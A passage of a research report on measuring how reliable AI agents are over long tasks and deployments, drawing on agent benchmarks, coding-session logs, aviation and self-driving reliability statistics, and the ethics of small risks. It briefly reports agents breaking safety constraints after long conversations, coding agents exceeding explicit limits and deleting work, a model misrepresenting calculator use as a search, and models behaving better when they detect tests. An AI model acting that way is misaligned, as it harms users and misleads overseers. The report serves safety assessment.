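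Interpreting the result as a change in the failure rate during a run also requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption: for the agent, a task that takes a person one hour is equivalent to the first hour of a longer task. Without this assumption, a shape above 1 may mean only that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human working time. For instance, a four-hour programming task might need an idea that no one-hour task needs, and the agent might be bound to fail from the first minute. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to cut the same task off at several points and run each version many times.

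Zhao cites an analysis of METR's repeated runs in which 83% of sets had either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% predicted for independent runs. An agent therefore tends to succeed consistently or fail consistently at a given task, so in a deployment, repeating a familiar job many times may add less risk than doing the same number of new jobs.

### Errors that lead to more errors

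Controlled experiments can directly measure whether a model's accuracy stays constant during a task, which METR's curves cannot, but they use artificial tasks. Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant accuracy behind their own formula for the longest task a model can complete. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

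Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even for Qwen3-32B, the best openly available model in this test, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen fraction were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Some models also did worse on turn 100 even when the history was entirely correct, which suggests that length itself was a problem. Larger models largely overcame this problem but remained sensitive to their own errors.

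Self-conditioning cannot raise the chance of a first error, because there is no earlier error to imitate. It can still make an irreparable failure more likely, since small mistakes usually come before a serious one. If the file-tidying agent misfiles a few documents, the record of those fixable mistakes could make it more likely to delete a file it should keep.

"Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect in this test, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They also managed much longer calculations. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers each model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent and equally likely at each step, its error rate would be about one in 9,750 steps.

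*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured the hazard separately for different parts of the same job. Qwen3-8B, a small model with its thinking mode turned off, worked through a list of 400 records. For each record, it had to update a count, copy a code, add two numbers, and report whether the code had appeared before. Over 20 runs, the hazard for recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% in the last 200. The hazards for copying and adding stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step, although the data are also consistent with a modest rise. The model never got the count wrong in 8,000 steps.

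The increase came from a harder task rather than a general loss of reliability. Later in the run, some codes had last appeared 150 or 300 records earlier, and the model often missed them. Duplicates only 5 or 40 records apart were no harder to spot late in the run than early on. The model also reported more new codes as duplicates, with 39 false alarms in the second half against one in the first. A single hazard for the agent would hide these differences and how sensitive they are to the model's input. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the count, which had been perfect, was wrong in all 20 runs.

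Newer models also do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code that simulates a three-dimensional world in which one event sets off the next. On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 (run in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool) scored about a fifth as much on 13-step tasks as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's coding tool, so the result depends on the surrounding software as well as the model. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of office-style computer work, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes, but no model completed more than 10% of those lasting 137 to 163 minutes. Both benchmarks compare different tasks at different lengths, as METR does, so neither can show whether the hazard rises within a task.

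### Finishing the task and doing harm

All of these tests count errors or unfinished work. An agent that gives up halfway fails its task but may do no damage. The file-tidying agent that skips a backup loses data even though it finishes its task. The hazard of task failure can therefore be higher or lower than the hazard of harm, and the two can change differently.

The benchmark of Shen and colleagues scores them separately. It contains 103 scenarios that involve email, files, finance, calendars and devices, network requests, or running scripts. In each one, a user gives the agent a task with a safety constraint, such as asking for approval before deleting any email. After some unrelated conversation, the user asks the agent to resume the task. The researchers varied the length of the conversation and whether the user repeated the constraint, which gives 412 cases. The long conversations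 ran to between 56 and 160 turns, and none contained an attack or a misleading instruction. GPT-5.5 produced these results:

| Conversation | Constraint repeated at the end | Finished safely | Finished unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Yes | 89.3% | 1.0% |
| Short | No | 90.3% | 1.0% |
| Long | Yes | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| Long | No | 76.3% | 12.4% |

The completion rate alone would barely have shown the problem. When the user did not repeat the constraint, GPT-5.5 finished 91.3% of tasks after a short conversation and 88.7% after a long one, but the share of tasks it finished unsafely rose from 1.0% to 12.4%.

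The headline figure uses a stricter definition, which counts a case only if, after a long conversation, the agent finished safely when the user repeated the constraint and unsafely when the user did not. For GPT-5.5, 11.5% of matched cases met this definition (95% interval 6.4% to 17.1%). Rates for the other six models ranged from 6.8% for Kimi-K2.6 to 27.8% for the small Qwen3.5-4B.

This is the most direct evidence here that the hazard of harm can grow over a long interaction. But it covers only two conversation lengths, so it can't show the shape of the increase. The rates are also per scenario, in scenarios designed to expose this weakness, so they don't estimate how often a deployed agent breaks a rule at any given step.

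The increase is at least partly avoidable. Shen and colleagues built a defence that stores safety constraints, shows the agent the relevant ones again when a task resumes, and checks proposed actions against them before they take effect. With this defence, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in the same test and finished 94.0% of tasks safely. On Qwen3.5-4B, restoring the constraints without checking actions cut the strict failure rate from 27.8% to 3.7%. But reminders can backfire. When Serval repeated all the rules before every record, the model made an error in recognising duplicates within the first 25 steps of every run.

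### Evidence from real coding sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. Using a language model, they found 16,118 episodes of misalignment, which they defined as breakdowns visible in the log because the developer corrected the agent or objected. Two human experts checked a sample of 200 episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

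When a session had misalignment, the next session in the same code repository had it 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without misalignment. This could mean that one failure leads to another, for example when an agent leaves behind faulty code that confuses the agent in the next session. It could also mean that some projects are harder for agents, or that some developers object more readily. As with METR's curves, a difference between cases can look like a change over time. The comparison is between whole sessions, so it does not show whether an agent becomes less reliable during a session.

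Between February 2025 and April 2026, misalignment episodes per user message fell. Better models may explain part of the decline, but command-line agents also became more common in the later months, and they had 0.051 episodes per message, compared with 0.132 for agents built into code editors. Violations of developers' explicit instructions made up a growing share of the episodes.

About 90.5% of episodes led only to extra effort or lost trust for the developer, and 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those, the agent had overstepped an explicit limit on what it was allowed to do. In one case, it rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work.

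Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,900. If sessions were independent and the rate stayed the same, the chance of at least one such episode would reach 50% after about 1,300 sessions. That figure is very rough, because the language model that graded severity agreed with the human experts only 64% of the time, and the logs omit any damage that the developer did not mention. Still, failures that are hard to reverse can be much rarer than other failures. There were almost 1,500 other episodes for every one that was hard to reverse.

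### Correcting errors as they happen

The million-move Towers of Hanoi run by Meyerson and colleagues is the strongest evidence that correction can keep errors at single steps from ruining a whole task. Besides voting on each move, their system used a fresh call of the model for every move, giving it only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. Without a long history to read, the model had no earlier mistakes to imitate, and its error rate per move stayed about the same as the puzzle grew.

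The system also threw away any answer that was too long or in the wrong format. Such answers were more likely to be wrong, and keeping them made it more likely that several samples would be wrong on the same move, which can lead a vote to the wrong answer. The researchers calculated that the lead the winning answer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it about doubles when a task goes from a thousand steps to a million. A long task therefore costs only modestly more per step than a short one.

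Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. If the model is right only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, requiring a three-vote lead selects the wrong answer 77% of the time, and requiring a ten-vote lead raises that to 98%.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found uneven error rates in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which the player swaps two rows of pieces by sliding and jumping them. Models made almost no errors on most moves but were wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in every run with 14 pieces on each side, in none with 15, and in 96% of runs with 16. Success depended more on whether the puzzle contained a move that the model consistently got wrong than on the puzzle's length, which is hard to reconcile with any smooth hazard curve.

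Their remedy is to look ahead when sampled answers disagree. The system has the model continue for eight moves from both the current position and the one before it, discards continuations that conflict with moves already made, and then takes a vote. This can expose a wrong move, which often leads to a contradiction a few moves later. With 15 pieces on each side, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from zero to 100%. With 13, the older model o4-mini went from zero to 76%. But the system looks ahead only if the first answers disagree, so a mistake that appears in every sample goes unchecked.

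Wrong steps are harder to spot outside puzzles. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports on 2,620 agent runs in which people labelled every step as correct or incorrect. The first mistake usually decided whether the run failed, and it was most often an error of reasoning or planning. Six advanced models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, could not reliably find it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, concludes that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. It describes one comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors and a much more accurate model only 16.7%. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are especially hard for them to self-correct. That comparison used old models, but self-correction was also rare in the coding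 sessions, where agents corrected themselves without prompting in only 3% of the misalignment episodes that visibly ended in a resolution.

Outside information can make correction easy. Serval secretly added ten to the model's count partway through a run, and in all 20 runs the model carried on from the wrong number. When the model was reminded of the true count before each new record, it returned to the right number within two steps, again in all 20 runs. The reminder worked because the experimenter's software had the correct count.

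Correction is therefore most useful when something outside the model can check a step and mistakes can be fixed later. For example, a programmer can run tests on new code and restore the old version if they fail. Deleting a file without a backup can't be fixed later, and even sampling several answers beforehand and taking a vote may not prevent it. If a long conversation has led the agent to overlook the instruction to make a backup, every sampled answer may favour deleting the file. A program that allows the deletion only if a backup exists would still prevent the mistake.

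## Can a failure rate low enough for a long deployment be measured?

Testing alone cannot measure a failure rate low enough for a very long deployment. To show with 95% confidence that an agent has at most a 1% chance of failing over a billion steps, a developer would need about 300 billion test steps without a failure. Newer methods can estimate rates too low to detect with ordinary tests, but each depends on assumptions that may not hold in a real deployment. A record of safe operation can support a claim about safety over a limited further period, as long as the model and its use stay much the same.

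### The rule of three

Suppose the file-tidying agent makes n test deletions and none of them goes wrong. If the deletions are independent and each has hazard p, a clean test has probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the hazard is the value of p at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 95% confidence, a thousand clean deletions rule out a hazard above 0.3%, and a million rule out a hazard above three in a million. If one deletion goes wrong in the test, the upper bound rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. By the same rule, a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples, as Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*

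Keeping the lifetime risk to 1% over a billion steps requires a hazard of about one in 100 billion per step. Setting 3/n equal to that hazard gives n = 300 billion. For a 1% risk, the test must be about 300 times as long as the deployment, however long the deployment is.

| Length of failure-free test, relative to the deployment | 95% upper bound on lifetime failure probability |
|---|---|
| Equal | 95% |
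| 3 times | 63% |
| 10 times | 26% |
| 30 times | 9.5% |
| 300 times | 1.0% |

A flawless rehearsal as long as the deployment itself therefore rules out very little, though it does not show that failure is likely.

Software is easier to test in bulk than most machines. If 10,000 copies each made one test deletion per second, they would finish 300 billion in just under a year. It is harder to make the results informative, because someone has to recognise every wrong deletion, the files have to resemble those the agent will handle in deployment, and the deletions have to be independent. A million runs on the same hundred folders provide much less evidence than a million runs on different folders. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what an assessor can conclude when the tests may not be independent. In the worst case, the system is slightly less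 reliable than required and its runs tend to succeed or fail together, so confidence that it meets the requirement can level off no matter how many more tests it passes.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Two papers from 1993 gave the classic statements of this limit for life-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. It would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and one failure is too few to estimate the rate well.

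Fixing bugs as they appear does not lower the failure rate fast enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years, because each successive bug causes failures more rarely.

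They found an exception for systems that act rarely and are quick to test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs per second needs 1.1 million years of testing, while one that receives one input per day needs 1.3 years. An agent with few opportunities to delete anything is easier to test for the same reason, because each opportunity can be allowed a larger part of the total permitted risk.

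Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, an observer who started with no opinion about its failure rate should give it an even chance of running for another t₀ without failing. For an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, the program must therefore already have run for a billion hours without failing.

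Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who claims much more than this must have had strong grounds for confidence before the test. They doubted that good development methods or mathematical proofs could provide such grounds for complex software. Strigini (2025) gives an example of how doubt can swamp a strong claim. If engineers are 90% sure that the chance of a mishap per mission is one in 10 million, but it would be one in 100 if they were wrong, the overall chance is

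0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³.

Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the engineers are wrong.

Self-driving cars have the same problem. In the United States, human driving leads to about one death per 100 million miles. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least that safe. Strigini (2021) converts this into 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 cars at 25 miles per hour. Showing that their death rate is 20% below that of human drivers takes far more miles if some deaths occur along the way. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives RAND's figure as 4.97 billion miles, with about 43 deaths expected over that distance.

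### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A test can show more than whether a failure occurred. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each test prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model refused every time in testing might still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing dangerous instructions.

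These small chances add up over many prompts, as hazards do over many steps. Much of the total risk often comes from the few riskiest prompts, so the researchers try to predict how risky the worst prompts in a much larger set will be.

The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least that high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts such a line for many distributions. If the line continues beyond the tested range, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor.

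For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it shrinks by the same fraction with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the forecast probability is 10^(−4.5), or about one in 32,000, for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts, and about one in 2,400 for the riskiest of 100,000.

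The researchers tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, including some that started from only 100 prompts, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. For the chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole set, forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by an average factor of about 20. If a forecast of 1% were too low by that factor, the true risk would be 20%.

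Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of prompts, but they tested it over at most three orders of magnitude. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt to the model. The method would probably miss a flaw that only an unusual input triggers, such as a rare file format, because none of the ten riskiest test prompts would show any sign of it.

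### Replaying real conversations

Test prompts are often unlike what users write. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that instead uses recent conversations with an existing model. OpenAI removes the last response from each conversation and has the new model write a replacement. Another model then checks the replacements for unwanted behaviour, and OpenAI uses the share that contain it as a forecast of the rate after release.

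Models also have difficulty distinguishing these simulated conversations from real use. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional evaluations. This matters because finding no failures in a test is poor evidence of how a model behaves in real use if it behaves better when it recognises a test.

According to OpenAI, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports that the method correctly predicted the direction of 12 out of 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold, while the difficult prompts that OpenAI normally uses got 7 right. For GPT-5.4, however, the method's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

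The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator and present this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software around the model. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences.

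Agents are harder to simulate, because an unreleased agent with access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI had another language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools in a test based on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. Given access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, this model produced simulations so realistic that a model comparing real and simulated runs mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

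### What the simulation can miss

OpenAI writes that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues do not give this limit in their paper, but it is consistent with their samples of about 200,000 conversations from each of three earlier models. A behaviour with that rate would appear once in such a sample on average.

For new kinds of misbehaviour, the paper sets a higher threshold of 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000. A behaviour at that rate would occur an average of 20 times in the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations that the researchers examined after release. They assume that their audit catches any new kind that occurs at least ten times, and that there are at most ten new kinds. By the union bound, the chance of missing at least one new kind with a rate at or above the threshold is then at most 5%.

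The table shows what these rates would mean in a deployment of a billion messages. Its figures assume that messages are independent and that the checks recognise every case.

| True rate | Chance of appearing in 200,000 simulated conversations | Expected cases in a billion messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 35,000 | 99.7% | 29,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 63% | 5,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 2% | 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.02% | 1 |
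| 1 in 100 billion | 0.0002% | 0.01 |

A behaviour with a rate just under 1 in 200,000 is below the stated limit, yet it could occur almost 5,000 times in a billion messages. By the rule of three, even a simulation of 200,000 conversations with no cases would exclude only rates above about 1 in 67,000, which would allow up to 15,000 cases. A developer could find and correct a pattern of awkward answers after release, but if each case were an irreparable loss, the deployment would need a rate near the one in the bottom row, which is 500,000 times lower than OpenAI's limit.

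Williams and colleagues acknowledge this gap and recommend other tests for rare catastrophic failures. They also suggest that researchers could simulate a higher proportion of conversations likely to go wrong, then correct the estimated rate for the biased selection.

### Making a rare output common

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar correction to a model's outputs. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so even a fixed prompt can lead to a failure once in a billion runs. Finding one by ordinary sampling would take about a billion runs.

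Their method, Iterative Unalignment, makes a copy of the model and adjusts its internal weights until the copy produces the rare output often. The researchers sample from the copy and correct for the change. If p(y) is the probability that the original model produces output y, and q(y) is the probability that the copy does, then

P(rare event) = average over the copy's outputs of [1 if the event occurs, otherwise 0] × p(y)/q(y).

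Suppose the event is one particular sentence, which the copy produces 10% of the time and the original once in a billion runs. Each occurrence in the copy's outputs then counts as 10⁻⁹/0.1, or 10⁻⁸. The sentence appears in a tenth of those outputs, so the average is 10⁻⁹, which is the original's true rate. A few hundred samples are enough to estimate it.

This technique, called importance sampling, is much harder to use when an event can happen in many ways. For example, an agent could destroy a folder with any of a dozen commands. If the copy learns to use only one of them, the estimate will usually leave out the rest and be too low. Small differences between the two models also multiply over a long output, which makes the estimate less stable.

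Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. When the event was the appearance of particular words or word fragments, and its probability was below one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Once they had trained the copy of GPT-2, the smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates, each using 128 samples, were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

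These experiments used models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, both small by current standards, and events that a program could check exactly. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and its estimate applies to a single prompt. A developer would still need to know how the risk varies across the prompts that users send, which Jones and colleagues address. Combining the two methods might make it possible to measure lower rates than either can alone, but the errors of both would affect the result.

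### From past safety to the next stretch

An AI developer could borrow the staged approach of aircraft certification, using each period of safe operation as evidence that the next will also be safe. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how long each period can be.

Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a partial statement of prior belief, such as the probability F that the system has no dangerous fault. It then assumes whatever else would make the future look worst. If the system has a fault with failure rate q per step, and has already completed T steps safely, the chance that it will complete another kT steps is

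[F + (1 − F)(1 − q)^((1+k)T)] / [F + (1 − F)(1 − q)^T].

The conservative answer is the lowest value of this expression for any q. A system with a very high q would almost certainly have failed already, and one with a very low q would probably survive the next stretch too. The worst case is a q in between, where a faulty system could plausibly have survived so far by luck but may soon fail. For a long record, the result depends only on F and on k, the ratio of the next stretch's length to the record's.

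| Next stretch, relative to the safe record | Prior confidence (F) needed for 95% confidence in no failure | Prior confidence (F) needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% as long | 7% | 53% |
| 20% as long | 50% | 86% |
| Equally long | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times as long | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times as long | 95% | 99% |

If the developer was 50% sure at the start that the file-tidying agent had no dangerous fault, a million safe deletions would justify 95% confidence that the next 200,000 will also be safe. To be as confident about the next 100 million, the developer would have to start out 95% sure, so the million safe deletions would add almost nothing. Prior confidence can also reduce the testing needed to show a low failure rate. In the self-driving example, 90% prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than the target reduces the fatality-free miles needed from 275 million to 69 million.

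Strong confidence that a system has no faults is as hard to justify for self-driving cars on public roads as for large language models, so Bishop and colleagues offer an approximation for early testing. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most one in 100 million kilometres. A rate at that limit adds only about one percentage point to the probability of an accident over the first million kilometres, so the assessor can treat the rate as zero. Over a billion kilometres, the same rate would make an accident almost certain, so the approximation can support a pilot but not a long deployment.

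Growth also shortens the permitted period. If k is 5 and the fleet stays the same size, one safe year supports the next five. If new vehicles join at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time, and the permitted period after one year is √(k + 1) − 1, or about 1.45 years. In another of the paper's examples, a company quadruples production after five years, which cuts the permitted period from 7.2 years to 4.5. An AI developer can add copies of a model much faster than a factory can build cars. If it ran ten times as many copies after the first year, the permitted period would shrink from five years to six months.

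### When the model or its use changes

All of this assumes that future operating conditions will be like past ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much an old record can support a safety claim when conditions change. In its example, a self-driving car has operated safely in winter and is about to operate in summer. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 driving scenarios in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confident for each season that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios.

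After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor can be 84.4% confident of this. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises the figure to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. More winter driving beyond that adds little, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is as safe as winter. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the car's software the same and leave updates to future work.

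Updates to a language model can change its failure rates considerably. Williams and colleagues measured how often successive versions of GPT-5 produced hateful content that OpenAI's rules forbid. The rate per 100,000 responses went from 11.4 for GPT-5 to 38.0 for GPT-5.1, then 17.8 for GPT-5.2 and 39.0 for GPT-5.4, all within about seven months. An update can also introduce a new kind of failure, as GPT-5.1 did with the calculator habit. It would be hard to justify 90% confidence that the next version will be no worse for any kind of failure.

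Rates can change even without a new model. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to OpenAI's own instructions to the models may explain part of it. Sheahan and Carroll replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private ones, and their forecasts for recent GPT-5 models were off by a factor of about three on average. But the errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents as for the rest. Those six kinds were largely absent from the older conversations.

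A developer's record of producing safe models gives only limited confidence that its next model will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini considered this kind of evidence for software in general. If n products in a row have met a strict reliability target, and the observer began with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next will also meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After nine successes that is 91%, which leaves a 9% chance that the tenth model misses the target, even on the generous assumption that the developer could verify the first nine.

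## How large a total risk should a deployment be allowed?

A *lifetime risk budget* is the largest lifetime failure probability that a developer or regulator will accept for a deployment. The right budget depends on how bad a failure would be, who would suffer from it and what the deployment achieves. Arithmetic can only show whether a limit on a smaller unit, such as an action, an hour or a model version, keeps the total risk within that budget. In aviation and nuclear power, the well-known limits per hour and per year came from rough judgements about a larger total. AI developers' published thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, and the headline ratings in Anthropic's risk reports of 2025 and 2026 do not specify a time period or a number of model copies.

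### Ignoring small risks

Nobody would need a risk budget if each risk were small enough to ignore. Risk analysts call such a risk *de minimis*. People routinely ignore tiny risks, and a manager who weighed every one-in-a-million mishap would get little else done.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) treats the general form of this view as a mistake. He grants that a one-in-a-million risk of causing a single death may not be worth thinking about. But suppose nuclear engineers ignored every chance of one in a million or less. Each component of a reactor might then have a one-in-a-million chance, on any day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. A hundred reactors with 1,000 such components each would run that risk a million times in ten days. If the failures were independent, the chance of a catastrophe in those ten days would be 63%.

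Parfit assumes that each chance really is one in a million. The engineers' rule, like any per-step bound, only permits chances of that size.

He thinks a tiny chance must count when people will take it very many times or when the stakes are very high. His example of high stakes is a US presidential election, in which one vote in a large marginal state might have a one-in-100-million chance of deciding the result. If electing the better candidate would benefit 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of that vote is twice the average benefit to one American, which may well exceed the trouble of voting.

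Counting every tiny chance also causes problems when the stakes can grow without limit. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory reckless if it ranks any sure payoff below an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. Such a theory implies that we should trade 100 more years of happy life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a vastly longer one. That is a reason to doubt Parfit's claim about high stakes, but not his claim about repetition, because a one-in-a-million chance becomes a large one after a million repetitions.

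### A cut-off for single acts

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) raises a related problem for moral theories that forbid certain acts outright, such as intentionally killing an innocent person. In its example, a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. Nobody knows for sure whether he intends to kill them, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. On the *threshold view*, shooting him is permissible if the probability that he is innocent is low enough.

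Now suppose there are two skiers, each threatening a different group. With an illustrative threshold of 5%, the argument runs as follows:

1. An act is permissible if its chance of killing an innocent person is at most 5%.
2. Each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, so shooting either one is permissible.
3. If the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%.
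4. The 5% threshold also applies to shooting both, so shooting both is impermissible.
5. If each of two acts is permissible, doing both is permissible.

The fifth premise, a version of what philosophers call agglomeration, contradicts what follows from the first four. The same conflict arises if each of an AI agent's deletions meets a risk limit of one in a million but a million deletions together exceed it.

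In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) argue that a cut-off for ignoring small risks of any kind will either have people ignore risks that nobody should ignore, such as the sure death of a person, or be unusable for people with limited time and information. For example, if exactly one of a million copies of a medical agent will kill a patient, each copy's risk is one in a million, so an analyst who applies the cut-off to each copy separately ignores a certain death. An analyst who treats "some copy kills a patient" as one outcome gives it a probability of 100%. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses this kind of dependence on how people divide up the possibilities as partition sensitivity.

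Applying the cut-off to the total avoids that result, but the analyst then has to find and add up all the small risks before ignoring any of them, which is the work the cut-off was meant to save. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) is a later reply to Aven and Seif, who defend the principle as useful in practice. Their defence is more convincing for a single decision than for a deployment, because a developer who expects a million deletions can easily multiply the risk of one deletion by a million.

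Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2019) reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that moral constraints protect individual persons rather than collections of them. In the example, each skier has a claim against being shot on weak evidence, but the evidence against each is strong. "Whichever of them is innocent" is not a further person with a claim of his own, so the fourth premise fails. On this view, a thousand customers who each face a 0.1% risk of losing their records might have no complaint, even if the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. But the reply doesn't help when an agent puts the same customer's records at risk a thousand times, because all the risk falls on one person.

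### A cut-off for a whole plan

Another reply keeps the cut-off but applies it to whole plans instead of single acts. If the limit is 1% per plan, an agent with a one-in-a-million risk per deletion may make about 10,000 deletions in each plan. The risk from Parfit's reactors would be well over that limit.

It is hard to decide what counts as one plan. Suppose the agent makes 100 deletions a day. A day's work has a 0.01% chance of an irreparable loss, which is within the limit. A year's work has a 3.6% chance, which exceeds it, but a developer could describe the year as four quarterly plans with a 0.9% chance each, and all four would be allowed. Plans can also be too broad. If one plan covered everything that every AI company does, a careful developer might have to stop because others had used up the limit, and nobody could calculate the total.

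A more workable rule is to count together all the steps that threaten the same kind of irreparable harm and that the same people authorise or could stop. The four quarters then form one plan, because the same managers control them all. The rule leaves some cases unclear, such as a model that a developer licenses to another company, but it is harder to manipulate than dividing the deployment by calendar period. It also requires the deployment to have a stated length, since an open-ended one has no definite number of steps. Regulators of long-lived machines usually deal with this problem by converting the total risk into a rate.

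### One in a billion per flight hour

Aircraft designers work to a limit of about one in a billion per flight hour on the average probability of a failure condition that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. According to an appendix to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, British regulators derived this limit in and after the 1960s, when they were certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde.

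| Starting point or assumption | Resulting limit per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Severe accidents from all causes occur about once in a million hours | 1 in 1 million |
| About 10% of them result from aircraft systems | 1 in 10 million for all systems together |
| An aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions | 1 in 1 billion for each condition |

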